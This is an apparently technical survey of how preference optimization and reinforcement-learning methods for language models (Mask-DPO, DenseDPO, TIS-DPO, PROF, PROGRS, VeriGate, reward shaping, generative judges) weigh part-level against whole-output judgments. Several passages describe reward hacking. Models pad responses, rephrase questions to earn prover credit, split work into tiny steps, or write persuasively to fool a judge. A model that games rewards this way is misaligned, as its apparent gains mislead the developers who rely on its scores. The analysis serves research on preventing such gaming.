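| First edit and original | 277 | 1525 |
| Final rewrite and original | 277 | 1612 |
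| Each version and the one before it, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the one before it, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and the ranked pairs corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. The differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance, so it is not clear that breaking a rewrite into separate edits helps. Unlike the model trained on ranked pairs, the models trained on edits had also first learned to imitate the final rewrites. But imitation alone did not help, scoring 1377.

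The extra labels took little time to collect. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark passages in two responses and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds to choose without marking passages. They probably spent most of the time reading.

Pairs this similar can be hard to train on. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO sometimes broke down completely on the step-by-step edits, and they used a different loss for all the edited pairs. A known danger is that the preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one. CH-Wang and colleagues also warn that a half-edited response may be worse than the original because its style or goals have become inconsistent. The edit then improves one part but harms the whole, and the edited version is still labeled as better.

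### Mask-DPO ignores sentences with misplaced credit

The second family of methods keeps complete responses. Mask-DPO removes two groups of sentences from the expanded DPO loss, the false ones in the preferred response and the true ones in the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i:\ s_i^w \text{ true}} \ell(s_i^w) - \beta \sum_{j:\ s_j^l \text{ false}} \ell(s_j^l)\Big)$$

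To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model ANAH-v2 labeled every sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected one.

They tested the trained models on 177 new questions using ANAH-v2, which measures the share of true sentences, and FactScore, which measures the share of true claims.

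| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO, without the mask | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

The mask raised the score by 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 on FactScore. FactScore gives every model much lower scores, so the two gains are not directly comparable. But ANAH-v2 also labeled the training data, so the model may have learned to write text that ANAH-v2 wrongly rates as accurate. FactScore is therefore the more independent test.

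Some of Mask-DPO's improvement in accuracy came from the model writing less. On a separate set of biography questions, Mask-DPO raised the FactScore from 30.29% to 39.39%. The average number of false claims fell from 31.57 to 15.24, but the average number of true claims also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16.

How Gu and colleagues built the pairs also mattered. In one test, they gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred responses but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The document should have made the preferred responses more accurate, but the trained model scored 39.43% on ANAH-v2, worse than before training. They suspect that the difference in prompts caused the drop.

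Mask-DPO would prefer response B to response A. The table shows what each method does to their sentences.

| Method | A's four true sentences | A's false sentence | B's five true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with A preferred | Up | Up | Down |
| DPO, with B preferred | Down | Down | Up |
| Mask-DPO, with B preferred | Ignored | Down | Up |
| The same mask, with A preferred | Up | Ignored | Ignored |

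Mask-DPO stops training from penalizing A's answer, but it still encourages B, which doesn't answer the question. The last row is a hypothetical version in which the person who asked picks the winner. It would encourage A's answer without encouraging the false sentence, which is the best result in the table. It still couldn't discourage B, because the mask depends only on truth and B's problem is relevance.

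Mask-DPO would never train on the pair in the last row. It drops any pair whose rejected response has no false sentences, and its winner is always the response with the larger share of true sentences. If people would have chosen the other response, the training data doesn't include that preference.

### DenseDPO gives each video segment its own winner

Mask-DPO spares the good parts of a rejected response but doesn't reward them. DenseDPO, the method that compares videos second by second, does reward them. Let *g*_f(*x*) measure how much better the model in training reconstructs segment *f* of video *x* from noise than the reference model does. For two videos *x*⁰ and *x*¹, the loss is

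$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DenseDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_f l_f \big(g_f(x^0) - g_f(x^1)\big)\Big)$$

Here *l*_f is 1 if the first video is better in segment *f* and −1 if the second is better. Segments with no clear winner have no effect. If the first video wins the first two segments and the second video wins the third, training makes the model more likely to produce all three winning segments.

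Over 60% of the pairs were mixed. Wu and colleagues explain that with a single label per pair, annotators would either call a mixed pair a tie, which wastes it, or choose the video with fewer defects, which also rewards that video's defects.

DenseDPO also addresses a bias toward slow motion. Video models produce clean clips when there is little movement, but fast movement often comes with flickering or distorted limbs. Annotators therefore tend to prefer the slower of two unrelated clips, and DPO teaches the model to generate less motion. DenseDPO makes both videos from the same real clip, which gives them similar motion, so this preference has less effect.

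Wu and colleagues tested the aligned pairs and the segment labels separately. The scores below come from VisionReward, an automated judge.

| Training | Visual quality | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.680 |
| DPO on unrelated pairs | 0.371 | 0.535 |
| Aligned pairs, one label per video | 0.341 | 0.652 |
| Aligned pairs, majority vote of segment labels | 0.342 | 0.645 |
| Aligned pairs, segment labels (DenseDPO) | 0.376 | 0.680 |

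Aligning the pairs restored most of the lost motion but reduced visual quality, probably because the two videos in each pair were so similar. Segment labels restored the quality and the rest of the motion. When the team collapsed the segment labels into one label per video (fourth row), the results were almost the same as with ordinary whole-video labels. The benefit therefore came from telling the model which segments were better, not from annotators labeling short clips more accurately.

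DenseDPO used 10,000 labeled pairs, compared with 30,000 for DPO, but annotation took about as long because each pair needed several judgments. It saved effort by letting training use a larger share of the labeled pairs. More than 80% had at least one segment with a winner, whereas with whole-video labels only about a third of the pairs were usable because the rest were ties.

Segment judgments were also easier for a language model. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people's overall preferences for only 53.45% of five-second videos when it judged them whole. Agreement rose to 70.59% when it judged each second separately and took a majority vote.

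But DenseDPO has no overall label to correct the segment labels. If one grotesque second makes a video unwatchable, the loss weights that second the same as any other. It also can't penalize a video in which a character's shirt changes color between segments if each segment looks fine alone.

The image dataset of marked defects, from Liang and colleagues, also marks the prompt words that a picture fails to match. Wu and colleagues report that the dataset improved DPO. Developers could use such marks by adapting the DenseDPO loss. The reconstruction error is a sum over positions in the image, so they could leave a six-fingered hand out of the sum for a preferred picture, much as Mask-DPO leaves out a false sentence. Giving regions opposite signs would be harder, because the same corner might show a face in one picture and sky in the other. The two pictures would first have to be aligned, as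 with video.

### Changing the weights but not the direction

Other methods give every part a positive weight. The good parts of a rejected response then receive a smaller penalty, but training still lowers their probability.

TIS-DPO gives each token a weight. It uses one model that favors the kind of text in preferred responses, π⁺, and another that favors the kind in rejected responses, π⁻. If π⁺ considers a token much more likely than π⁻ does, the token is probably good. Let *d*ₜ be the logarithm of the token's probability under π⁺ divided by its probability under π⁻, with anything below −0.5 raised to −0.5 and anything above 1.5 lowered to 1.5. The weight is

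$$w_t = e^{\mu d_t}$$

In preferred responses μ is 1, so weights range from 0.61 for the worst tokens to 4.48 for the best. In rejected responses μ is −1, so they range from 0.22 for the best tokens to 1.65 for the worst. The best tokens in a rejected response get about one-seventh the penalty of the worst.

Liu and colleagues got the best results when they trained π⁺ with ordinary DPO and π⁻ with DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped. After they trained LLaMA2-7B on pairs about safety, 74.4% of its responses to harmful requests were safe with DPO, compared with 96.7% with TIS-DPO. TIS-DPO needs about three times as much computation, but training three times as long with DPO raised DPO's share only to 79.8%. TIS-DPO with random weights reached only 21%.

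The token weights tend to rise toward the end of long responses, regardless of what the tokens there contribute. They are also not an independent judgment of the parts, because both models learn from the overall labels.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about how often the tokens of the preferred response have an average reward no higher than those of the rejected one. If both responses have *n* tokens, and all token rewards fall within a range of width *c*, their bound becomes

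$$P(\text{preferred average} \le \text{rejected average}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{n\,\Delta^2}{c^2}\right)$$

Here Δ is the expected gap between the two averages. Under the formula, a larger gap means less noisy data. With 100 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 78% for a gap of 0.1 and 11% for a gap of 0.3. An appendix to the paper states this relationship correctly, but the main text reverses it.

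The theorem is weak support for the method. Its upper bound rises when token rewards vary over a wider range, which fits the paper's argument that uneven tokens cause problems, but a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the event becomes more common. The inequality behind the theorem also assumes that token rewards are independent, which is unrealistic for text. The experimental results don't depend on the theorem.

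Except for exact ties, the event in the theorem is a reversal, in which the mean token reward favors one response and the overall label favors the other. Liu and colleagues call this noise, which treats the token rewards as right and the label as wrong. But if the token rewards for responses A and B measured only truth, the label would be right and the average would be misleading.

Full-Step-DPO gives weights to reasoning steps. If *r*ᵢ is the score of step *i* from a process reward model (PRM), the weights are

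$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(preferred)} \qquad\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

The constant γ controls how much the scores affect each step's share of the penalty. Suppose a rejected solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. With γ = 1, the bad step gets 50% of the penalty and each good step gets 25%. With γ = 5, the bad step gets 94%. As γ approaches zero, the weights of all steps in a solution become equal. Xu, Mao and colleagues say this makes the method equivalent to DPO, but the weights in each solution add up to 1, so steps in longer solutions would count for less than they do in DPO.

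The Full-Step-DPO paper reports that its method beat both DPO and Step-DPO with four base models. Its process reward model learns from labels that mark every step of a solution as good if the final answer is right and bad if it is wrong, so no one has to find the first error. As in the 2022 experiments by Uesato and colleagues, such a model can still learn to recognize bad steps, because they appear more often in failed solutions. But it may give a high score to a flawed step that usually leads to the right answer.

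*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to score each sentence on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, then combines the scores into a weight for that sentence. Unlike Mask-DPO, it can therefore account for response B's failure to answer the question. If one response has more sentences than the other, the method keeps only its best sentences if it was preferred, or its worst if it was rejected, so that both responses have the same number.

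The paper says that the better parts of a rejected response receive less of a penalty, but its weights appear to do the opposite. The loss multiplies each sentence's term by that sentence's own score, in rejected responses as well as preferred ones. In the published code, a rejected sentence with top marks on every aspect gets twice the weight of one with the lowest marks, so training pushes it down harder. The method protects good sentences only by leaving some out, which it can do only when the rejected response is the longer one.

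This may be one reason 2D-DPO's gains were small for models that had already had preference training. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, 2D-DPO had a win rate of 30.3% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, compared with 29.4% for DPO. Each figure is uncertain by about two points. With a Llama 3 model that had not yet had preference training, the win rate was 6.9%, compared with 3.7% for DPO.

### Which methods can train on a reversal?

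Like Mask-DPO, most of the other methods exclude reversals, or nearly do, though for different reasons.

| Method | What determines the winner | Reversals in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO and the 2026 version | The better next step | None, because it doesn't compare complete responses |
| GPO | The right final answer | Possible |
| Edited pairs | The edited version is assumed to be better | None, unless an edit harms the whole |
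| Mask-DPO | The share of true sentences | None |
| DenseDPO | A separate winner for each segment | None, because there is no overall winner |
| TIS-DPO | The dataset's overall label | Possible |
| Full-Step-DPO | The right final answer, then the step scores | Very few |
| 2D-DPO | The existing label on each pair | Possible |

Full-Step-DPO samples 32 solutions to each problem. It pairs the four correct solutions that have the highest average step scores with the four wrong ones that have the lowest. This gives cleaner pairs, but it tends to exclude cases where the steps and the answer disagree, such as a correct solution with poor steps or a wrong one with good steps. An iterative version of 2D-DPO chooses the winner by its combined part scores, which excludes reversals in the same way as Mask-DPO.

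When the part scores and the overall label disagree about which response is better, the overall label decides the direction of every update in TIS-DPO and 2D-DPO. All the weights are positive, so the part scores change only the size of each update. If a person prefers A to B, both methods still train the model to raise the probability of A's false sentence and lower the probability of whichever of B's true sentences they keep.

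None of these experiments shows how the methods perform on reversals. Testing that would require overall preferences and part-level labels made separately on the same responses. The data from CH-Wang and colleagues comes close, because annotators marked the passages they disliked in two responses and also chose the better one. Researchers could search it for pairs where the annotator chose the response with more disliked passages, but the same person made both judgments, so one may have influenced the other.

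## How can reinforcement learning use both signals?

Outcome rewards can reinforce flawed reasoning, and part-level rewards can reinforce padding. Many developers combine the two so that each limits the damage from the other. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, but then one can outweigh the other.

### When a weighted sum overturns the outcome

Let *O* be a response's outcome reward and *P* its combined part score. The weighted sum is *R* = *O* + *wP*, and a wrong response earns more than a right one only if

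$$w\,(P_{\text{wrong}} - P_{\text{right}}) > O_{\text{right}} - O_{\text{wrong}}$$

An answer checker that returns 1 or 0 gives a right response 1 more point than a wrong one. If *P* is the mean of step scores between 0 and 1, it can differ by at most 1 between responses, so with a weight below 1 a wrong response never earns as much as a right one. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the step scores, which can grow with every step. With *w* = 0.2, a wrong response with twelve steps that each score 0.9 earns 2.16, while a right one with four such steps earns 1.72.

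Many papers use weights that add up to 1, so that *R* = (1 − λ)*O* + λ*P*. A wrong response then earns a higher reward than a correct one if its part score is higher by more than (1 − λ)/λ.

| Weight on part scores (λ) | Lead a wrong response must exceed to win |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 (impossible with a mean) |
| 50% | 1 (it can tie but not win) |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Letting part scores overturn the outcome is not always harmful. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, the reward with 90% weight on the process produced the best reasoning of any trained version and nearly the highest accuracy.

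*ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares an equal mix of the outcome reward and a part score with two alternatives. The part score is the share of key intermediate conclusions that a response contains, and a conclusion is key if several correct solutions share it. One alternative uses the larger of the two scores as the reward. The other trains on part scores first and then only on answers. The table shows results on the hard problems in MATH-500 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

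| Reward | Accuracy | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 41.8% | 1,761 |
| Equal mix | 46.3% | 5,755 |
| Larger of the two | 42.5% | 2,428 |
| Part scores, then answers | 49.3% | 2,659 |

The equal mix more than tripled the length. Under that rule, a response with the right answer can still get a higher reward by including more of the key conclusions, whereas under the "larger of the two" rule it already has the maximum. Training in two stages worked best here, but with ordinary GRPO it cut the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.1% to 83.0%.

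Even a tiny weight on part scores can matter a great deal. When every response to a question fails, the outcome rewards are equal and only the part scores differ. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{wP_i - \text{mean}(wP)}{\text{std}(wP)} = \frac{P_i - \text{mean}(P)}{\text{std}(P)}$$

Suppose four failed responses have part scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether *w* is 0.01 or 1. The differences in part scores could be noise, but they affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does on other questions. The same happens when every response is right.

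Groups in which every response fails are common. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report in *VeriGate* that before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder collection. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41.7% and 79.2%.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Researchers who trained simulated robots and vehicles ran into a similar problem in the 1990s. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point together, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment with a more realistic bicycle,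 the agent similarly rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this with *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which might estimate the chance of success from there. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

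Here γ is a discount on later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discount. The bicycle now loses 3 points for each move away from the goal, so riding back and forth no longer earns points.

With γ = 1, the bonuses over a complete response add up to

$$\big(\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every finished response to 0, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the question. All responses to a question then receive the same total bonus, so their ranking and the best way to respond don't change.

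For example, suppose a question has a potential of 0.5.

| | Potential at each point | Bonuses | Total bonus | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.1, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong response | 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 0 | 0.4, 0.05, −0.95 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The wrong response looked more promising throughout, but the right one still wins by exactly 1.

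Shaping can therefore change how quickly a model learns, but not what it should learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, shaping has the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the benefit of shaping depends on those initial estimates. Shaping can help only when an algorithm credits steps separately. If GRPO gives each response only one total reward, shaping has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes the bonus that all the responses share.

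Ordinary PRM scores have no such guarantee, though a particular PRM could still be harmless on a particular task. A PRM rates each step, and the ratings don't cancel when added, so restating the problem can earn another 0.9. Under potential-based shaping, a restatement that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea in terms of loops, where the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero. A generalization of this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best behavior stays the same.

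The guarantee also limits what shaping can do about conflicts between part-level and whole-output judgments. A sound solution and a spurious success receive the same outcome reward and the same total bonus. Shaping therefore resolves every reversal in favor of the outcome and can't reward a sound solution more than a spurious success.

### Rewarding progress

By 2024, using automatically labeled PRMs as rewards had improved results by only 1% to 2% over outcome reward models. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step's reward should be its advantage, the change it makes in the chance of success. They call this progress and estimate it using a second model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution. The effective reward for step *a* after partial solution *s* is

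$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

Here *Q*^π is the chance that the model in training succeeds after the step. *V*^μ and *Q*^μ are the prover's chances of success before and after the step, and α is a weight.

Using the model in training as its own prover would add nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards the progress it would measure. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step. One option between these extremes is to let the model try *K* times and count a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. The table shows how much progress each prover would measure for a step that raises *q* from 10% to 20%.

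| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| Best of 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% and made learning about six times faster. The smaller model was the better prover for both. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in it, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem from there, so rephrasing earned a high score.

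Progress is a change in potential, and Setlur and colleagues cite the 1999 work as inspiration, but its guarantee does not carry over to their method. If each step also received credit for all later progress, the changes would cancel as before. Their method credits a step only with its own progress. As a result, a step that helps the prover can be favored even if it hurts the model being trained. This happens when α times its lead in progress exceeds its deficit in *Q*^π, the same overturning condition applied to single steps. Their theory therefore requires a prover that does not disagree too strongly with the model about which steps are good.

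### PROF discards conflicting responses

PROF, the filtering method from Ye and colleagues, never adds part scores to the reward. It uses them to choose which responses to train on:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, such as 16.
2. An answer checker separates right solutions from wrong ones, and a PRM scores every step.
3. PROF averages each solution's step scores and subtracts a penalty if the solution has only one step or too many.
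4. It decides how many of each kind to keep, such as 8 in total, with as even a split as possible.
5. It keeps the right solutions with the highest scores. One version keeps wrong solutions at random, and another keeps those with the lowest scores.
6. GRPO trains on the remaining solutions using only outcome rewards.

For step 5, the ranking rule in the published algorithm, read literally, would keep the incorrect solutions with the highest step scores, but the paper's description makes the intention clear.

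PROF ranks right and wrong solutions separately because wrong solutions often contain several sound steps, which raise their average scores. When Ye and colleagues ranked all the solutions together, the filter upset the balance between right and wrong solutions and gave the worst results of any version. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Starting model | Outcome only | Weighted sum | PROF, ranking right solutions | PROF, ranking both |
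|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The weighted sum did worse than outcome rewards alone with every model, and its responses became long and repetitive. The outcome's weight in this comparison is unclear. Ye and colleagues describe adding the mean step score, with a weight of 0.8, to the outcome reward, so a wrong answer could never score higher than a correct one. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, write the same baseline with weights that add up to 1, which would give the outcome a weight of only 0.2. They also found that such a mixture did worse than GRPO with all three models they tested.

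With PROF, the PRM can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, which probably explains the method's stability. Replacing the PRM with a much smaller one reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 51.7% to 51.0%, using the better version of PROF in each case. However, the PRM's scores still determine which right answers training reinforces, so a model could learn to write right answers in a style that the PRM scores highly.

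The filter is only moderately accurate. When it discarded the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers in one sample, it removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. This cuts the share with flawed reasoning from 26% to about 18%. After training, 6% of PROF's correct answers contained flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for GRPO. PROF also generates solutions it never trains on, but it still outperformed GRPO when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

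### PROGRS compares wrong answers with one another

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep part scores in the reward but remove the average bonus for wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, computes the usual outcome advantage and adds a process bonus:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i, \qquad \tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \text{mean}(S_{\text{wrong}}) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

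Here *S*ᵢ is the response's process score, and the mean covers the wrong responses to the same question. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues don't center the scores of right responses, because doing so would reduce the lead of right responses over wrong ones and gave worse results in early experiments.

One problem was to maximize a fraction involving four positive numbers. The model assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4. The steps looked orderly, so the solution's process score was 0.736. Centering subtracted the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, 0.643, which reduced its bonus to 0.093.

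Suppose that seven of the eight solutions in a group are wrong and λ is 1. Each wrong solution then has an outcome advantage of −0.38. Adding the uncentered score gives this solution a total of 0.36, so training would make it more likely, though a right solution would still get a much higher total. With the centered score, the total is −0.29, so training would make it less likely.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues center by subtracting a constant from only the wrong responses, which amounts to a larger penalty for wrong answers. Their argument that centering only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged would hold if they subtracted the constant from every response. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from a stronger outcome signal.

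PROGRS also favors solutions with consistent step scores. It divides the steps into windows of three and lowers a window's score when the step scores vary. Three steps scored 0.7 each keep a score of 0.7, but steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 get about 0.47, even though their mean is also 0.7.

With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, PROGRS did better than outcome-only training, and both of its components helped.

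| Training, with eight solutions per problem | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 35.6% |
| PROGRS without centering | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS without the steadiness penalty | 71.8% | 32.5% |

The advantage was less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS beat the stronger outcome-only baseline on three of six benchmarks, including MATH-500 (81.5% versus 77.3%). But it scored lower on the other three, including a 2023 competition set (57.0% versus 66.0%), and slightly lower on average.

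### VeriGate waits until every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses part scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, since the outcomes then offer nothing to learn from. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO, and if every answer is right, the method does nothing. For an all-wrong group, a process reward model scores the steps, and each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones. The algorithm then subtracts the average credit of all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation.

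Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 12% for one with 7 billion. Relative gains are large when the starting score is low. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The table covers the smaller model.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
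| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO, a modified version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made the biggest difference, turning the product of step scores from a very harmful reward into a useful one. Giving more detailed credit for steps added about one point, and VeriGate beat the better outcome-only method by only about one point.

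Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if a new writing style shifts or rescales every step's credit in a group by the same amount. This rules out one kind of reward hacking, but not padding. If step scores are between 0 and 1, adding each step's score to all later scores favors long responses. Suppose one failed response has steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another has five steps scoring 0.5 each. The second step's credit is 1.1 in the first response and 2.0 in the other. The average over all eight steps is 1.35, so training discourages the step that scored 0.9 and encourages the one that scored 0.5.

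The gate limits the damage, because the PRM loses its influence as soon as one sampled answer is right. But on very hard problems, the model may rarely sample a right answer. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on prompts that the model still failed after a round of GRPO, the answer checker's reward stayed close to zero with every method, including VeriGate.

The methods differ mainly in which signal they use for each kind of group.

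| Method | Mixed answers | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Outcome | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weighted sum | Both | Part scores | Part scores |
| PROF | Outcome, after filtering by part scores | Nothing | Nothing |
| PROGRS | Both | Part scores | Part scores |
| VeriGate | Outcome | Part scores | Nothing |

### What discarding loses

PROF's stricter version drops wrong solutions that contain good steps, which protects those steps from a penalty but also keeps the model from learning from them. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions to see how much such filtering could waste. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. According to *InT* (2026), earlier studies found that failed attempts also average 10,000 to 15,000 more tokens than successful ones.

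Some of these openings are useful. Liu and colleagues had a model attempt 30 competition problems 32 times each, then restarted it 32 times from the correct opening of each failed attempt. For eight problems, all the original attempts failed but at least one restart succeeded. This doesn't prove that the openings were responsible, because a problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 restarts, and that many attempts from scratch might also have produced a success.

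VPPO keeps wrong solutions but gives partial credit to the steps before the first error, which a process reward model locates. Those steps earn 0.5, and everything after the error earns 0. A right solution earns 1. The algorithm averages the credit over each solution's tokens and subtracts the group's mean.

| | Right solution | Sound opening of a wrong solution | Rest of the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
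| Outcome only | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| VPPO | 0.625 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

If three of the four solutions were correct, the sound opening would have an advantage of −0.29 even under VPPO. Liu and colleagues found that raising such negative values to zero worked better for a stronger, instruction-tuned model.

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO with each of three Qwen models, averaged over eight benchmarks. But the first version encouraged the model to split its work into many tiny steps so that more text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding credit from the end of each correct opening. They withhold it from a stretch as long as the question, a length they acknowledge is a rule of thumb.

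Misplaced blame is also a problem for agents, which may take many actions before they get a result. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that agents often retry after a tool call fails. If the final answer is wrong, training penalizes the retries, including those that worked. Retries are more common in failed attempts at the task, so outcome rewards can discourage agents from recovering from errors.

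*TrajEvolve* (2026) keeps the actions an agent took before the error and has the agent continue from there. It runs the new attempt in the environment and uses the result as the reward, so part-level judgments determine where to restart but not what counts as success. Most training is still simpler. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls one outcome reward spread over the whole attempt the "workhorse" and lists credit for individual turns as an open problem.

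### Tasks without an answer checker

PROF, PROGRS and VeriGate all require a way to tell which responses succeeded, but a request for advice or an essay has no answer to check. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe possible substitutes for a checker, including a majority vote among the model's own answers and a simulated user that gives an emotion score after each reply.

Substitutes for a correctness check can change how a method works. If the most common answer counts as right, every group has at least one response that counts as right, so VeriGate never uses its part scores. PROF would select the best-reasoned responses with the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. With a simulated user's scores, developers would first have to decide which score counts as a success.

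Another approach is to judge each response on several criteria and combine the findings into one reward. With a fixed formula, the reward might be the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *c*ₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight. Suppose one vital criterion has a weight of 5 and ten minor ones have a weight of 1 each. A response that meets only the minor criteria gets 10/15, or 67%. One that meets the vital criterion and four minor ones gets 9/15, or 60%. This is the overturning condition again, with the vital criterion in place of the outcome. Raising the vital weight above 6 would reverse this ranking, and raising it above 10 would make the vital criterion outweigh all ten minor ones combined.

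Alternatively, a model judge can read the response along with the findings and give one score. It can discount a missing detail that is unimportant for this request, or give a low score to five true sentences because none answers the question. It can also penalize a flaw that no criterion covers. But the judge may ignore the findings. If it is biased toward confident writing, it can give a high score to a response even when the findings identify a factual error.

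The two approaches also fail differently in training. A model scored by a formula can learn to collect the easiest points, but developers can see which criteria it neglects and change the weights. If a judge scores the model instead, it can learn to be persuasive, which is harder to detect, though developers could look for scores that rise while the number of criteria met stays flat. The judge's scores are also noisy, and when all the responses in a group are equally good, GRPO will turn this noise into full-sized advantages.

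The earlier comparisons of model judges with and without checklists offer some support for letting a judge weigh the findings. But checklists helped less when judges scored single responses, as GRPO requires.

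## What if a judge's critique contradicts its own verdict?

A *generative reward model* is a language model that compares two responses by writing a critique of them and then choosing one. The critique consists of part-level judgments about particular strengths and flaws, while the choice is a whole-output judgment. The critique may give false or trivial reasons for the choice, or even favor the response that the model rejects.

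Developers usually train these judges by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. They don't score the critique separately.

### Why guessing pays

A blind guess between two responses is right half the time. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other half are flawed and leave the verdict to a coin flip. A third of the judge's right verdicts will then come with flawed critiques.

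*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the January 2026 study that found few mismatches on MATH-500, found many more among judges. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared responses and wrote their reasons. They counted a judge's critique as sound if it shared enough of its main arguments with the human critique.

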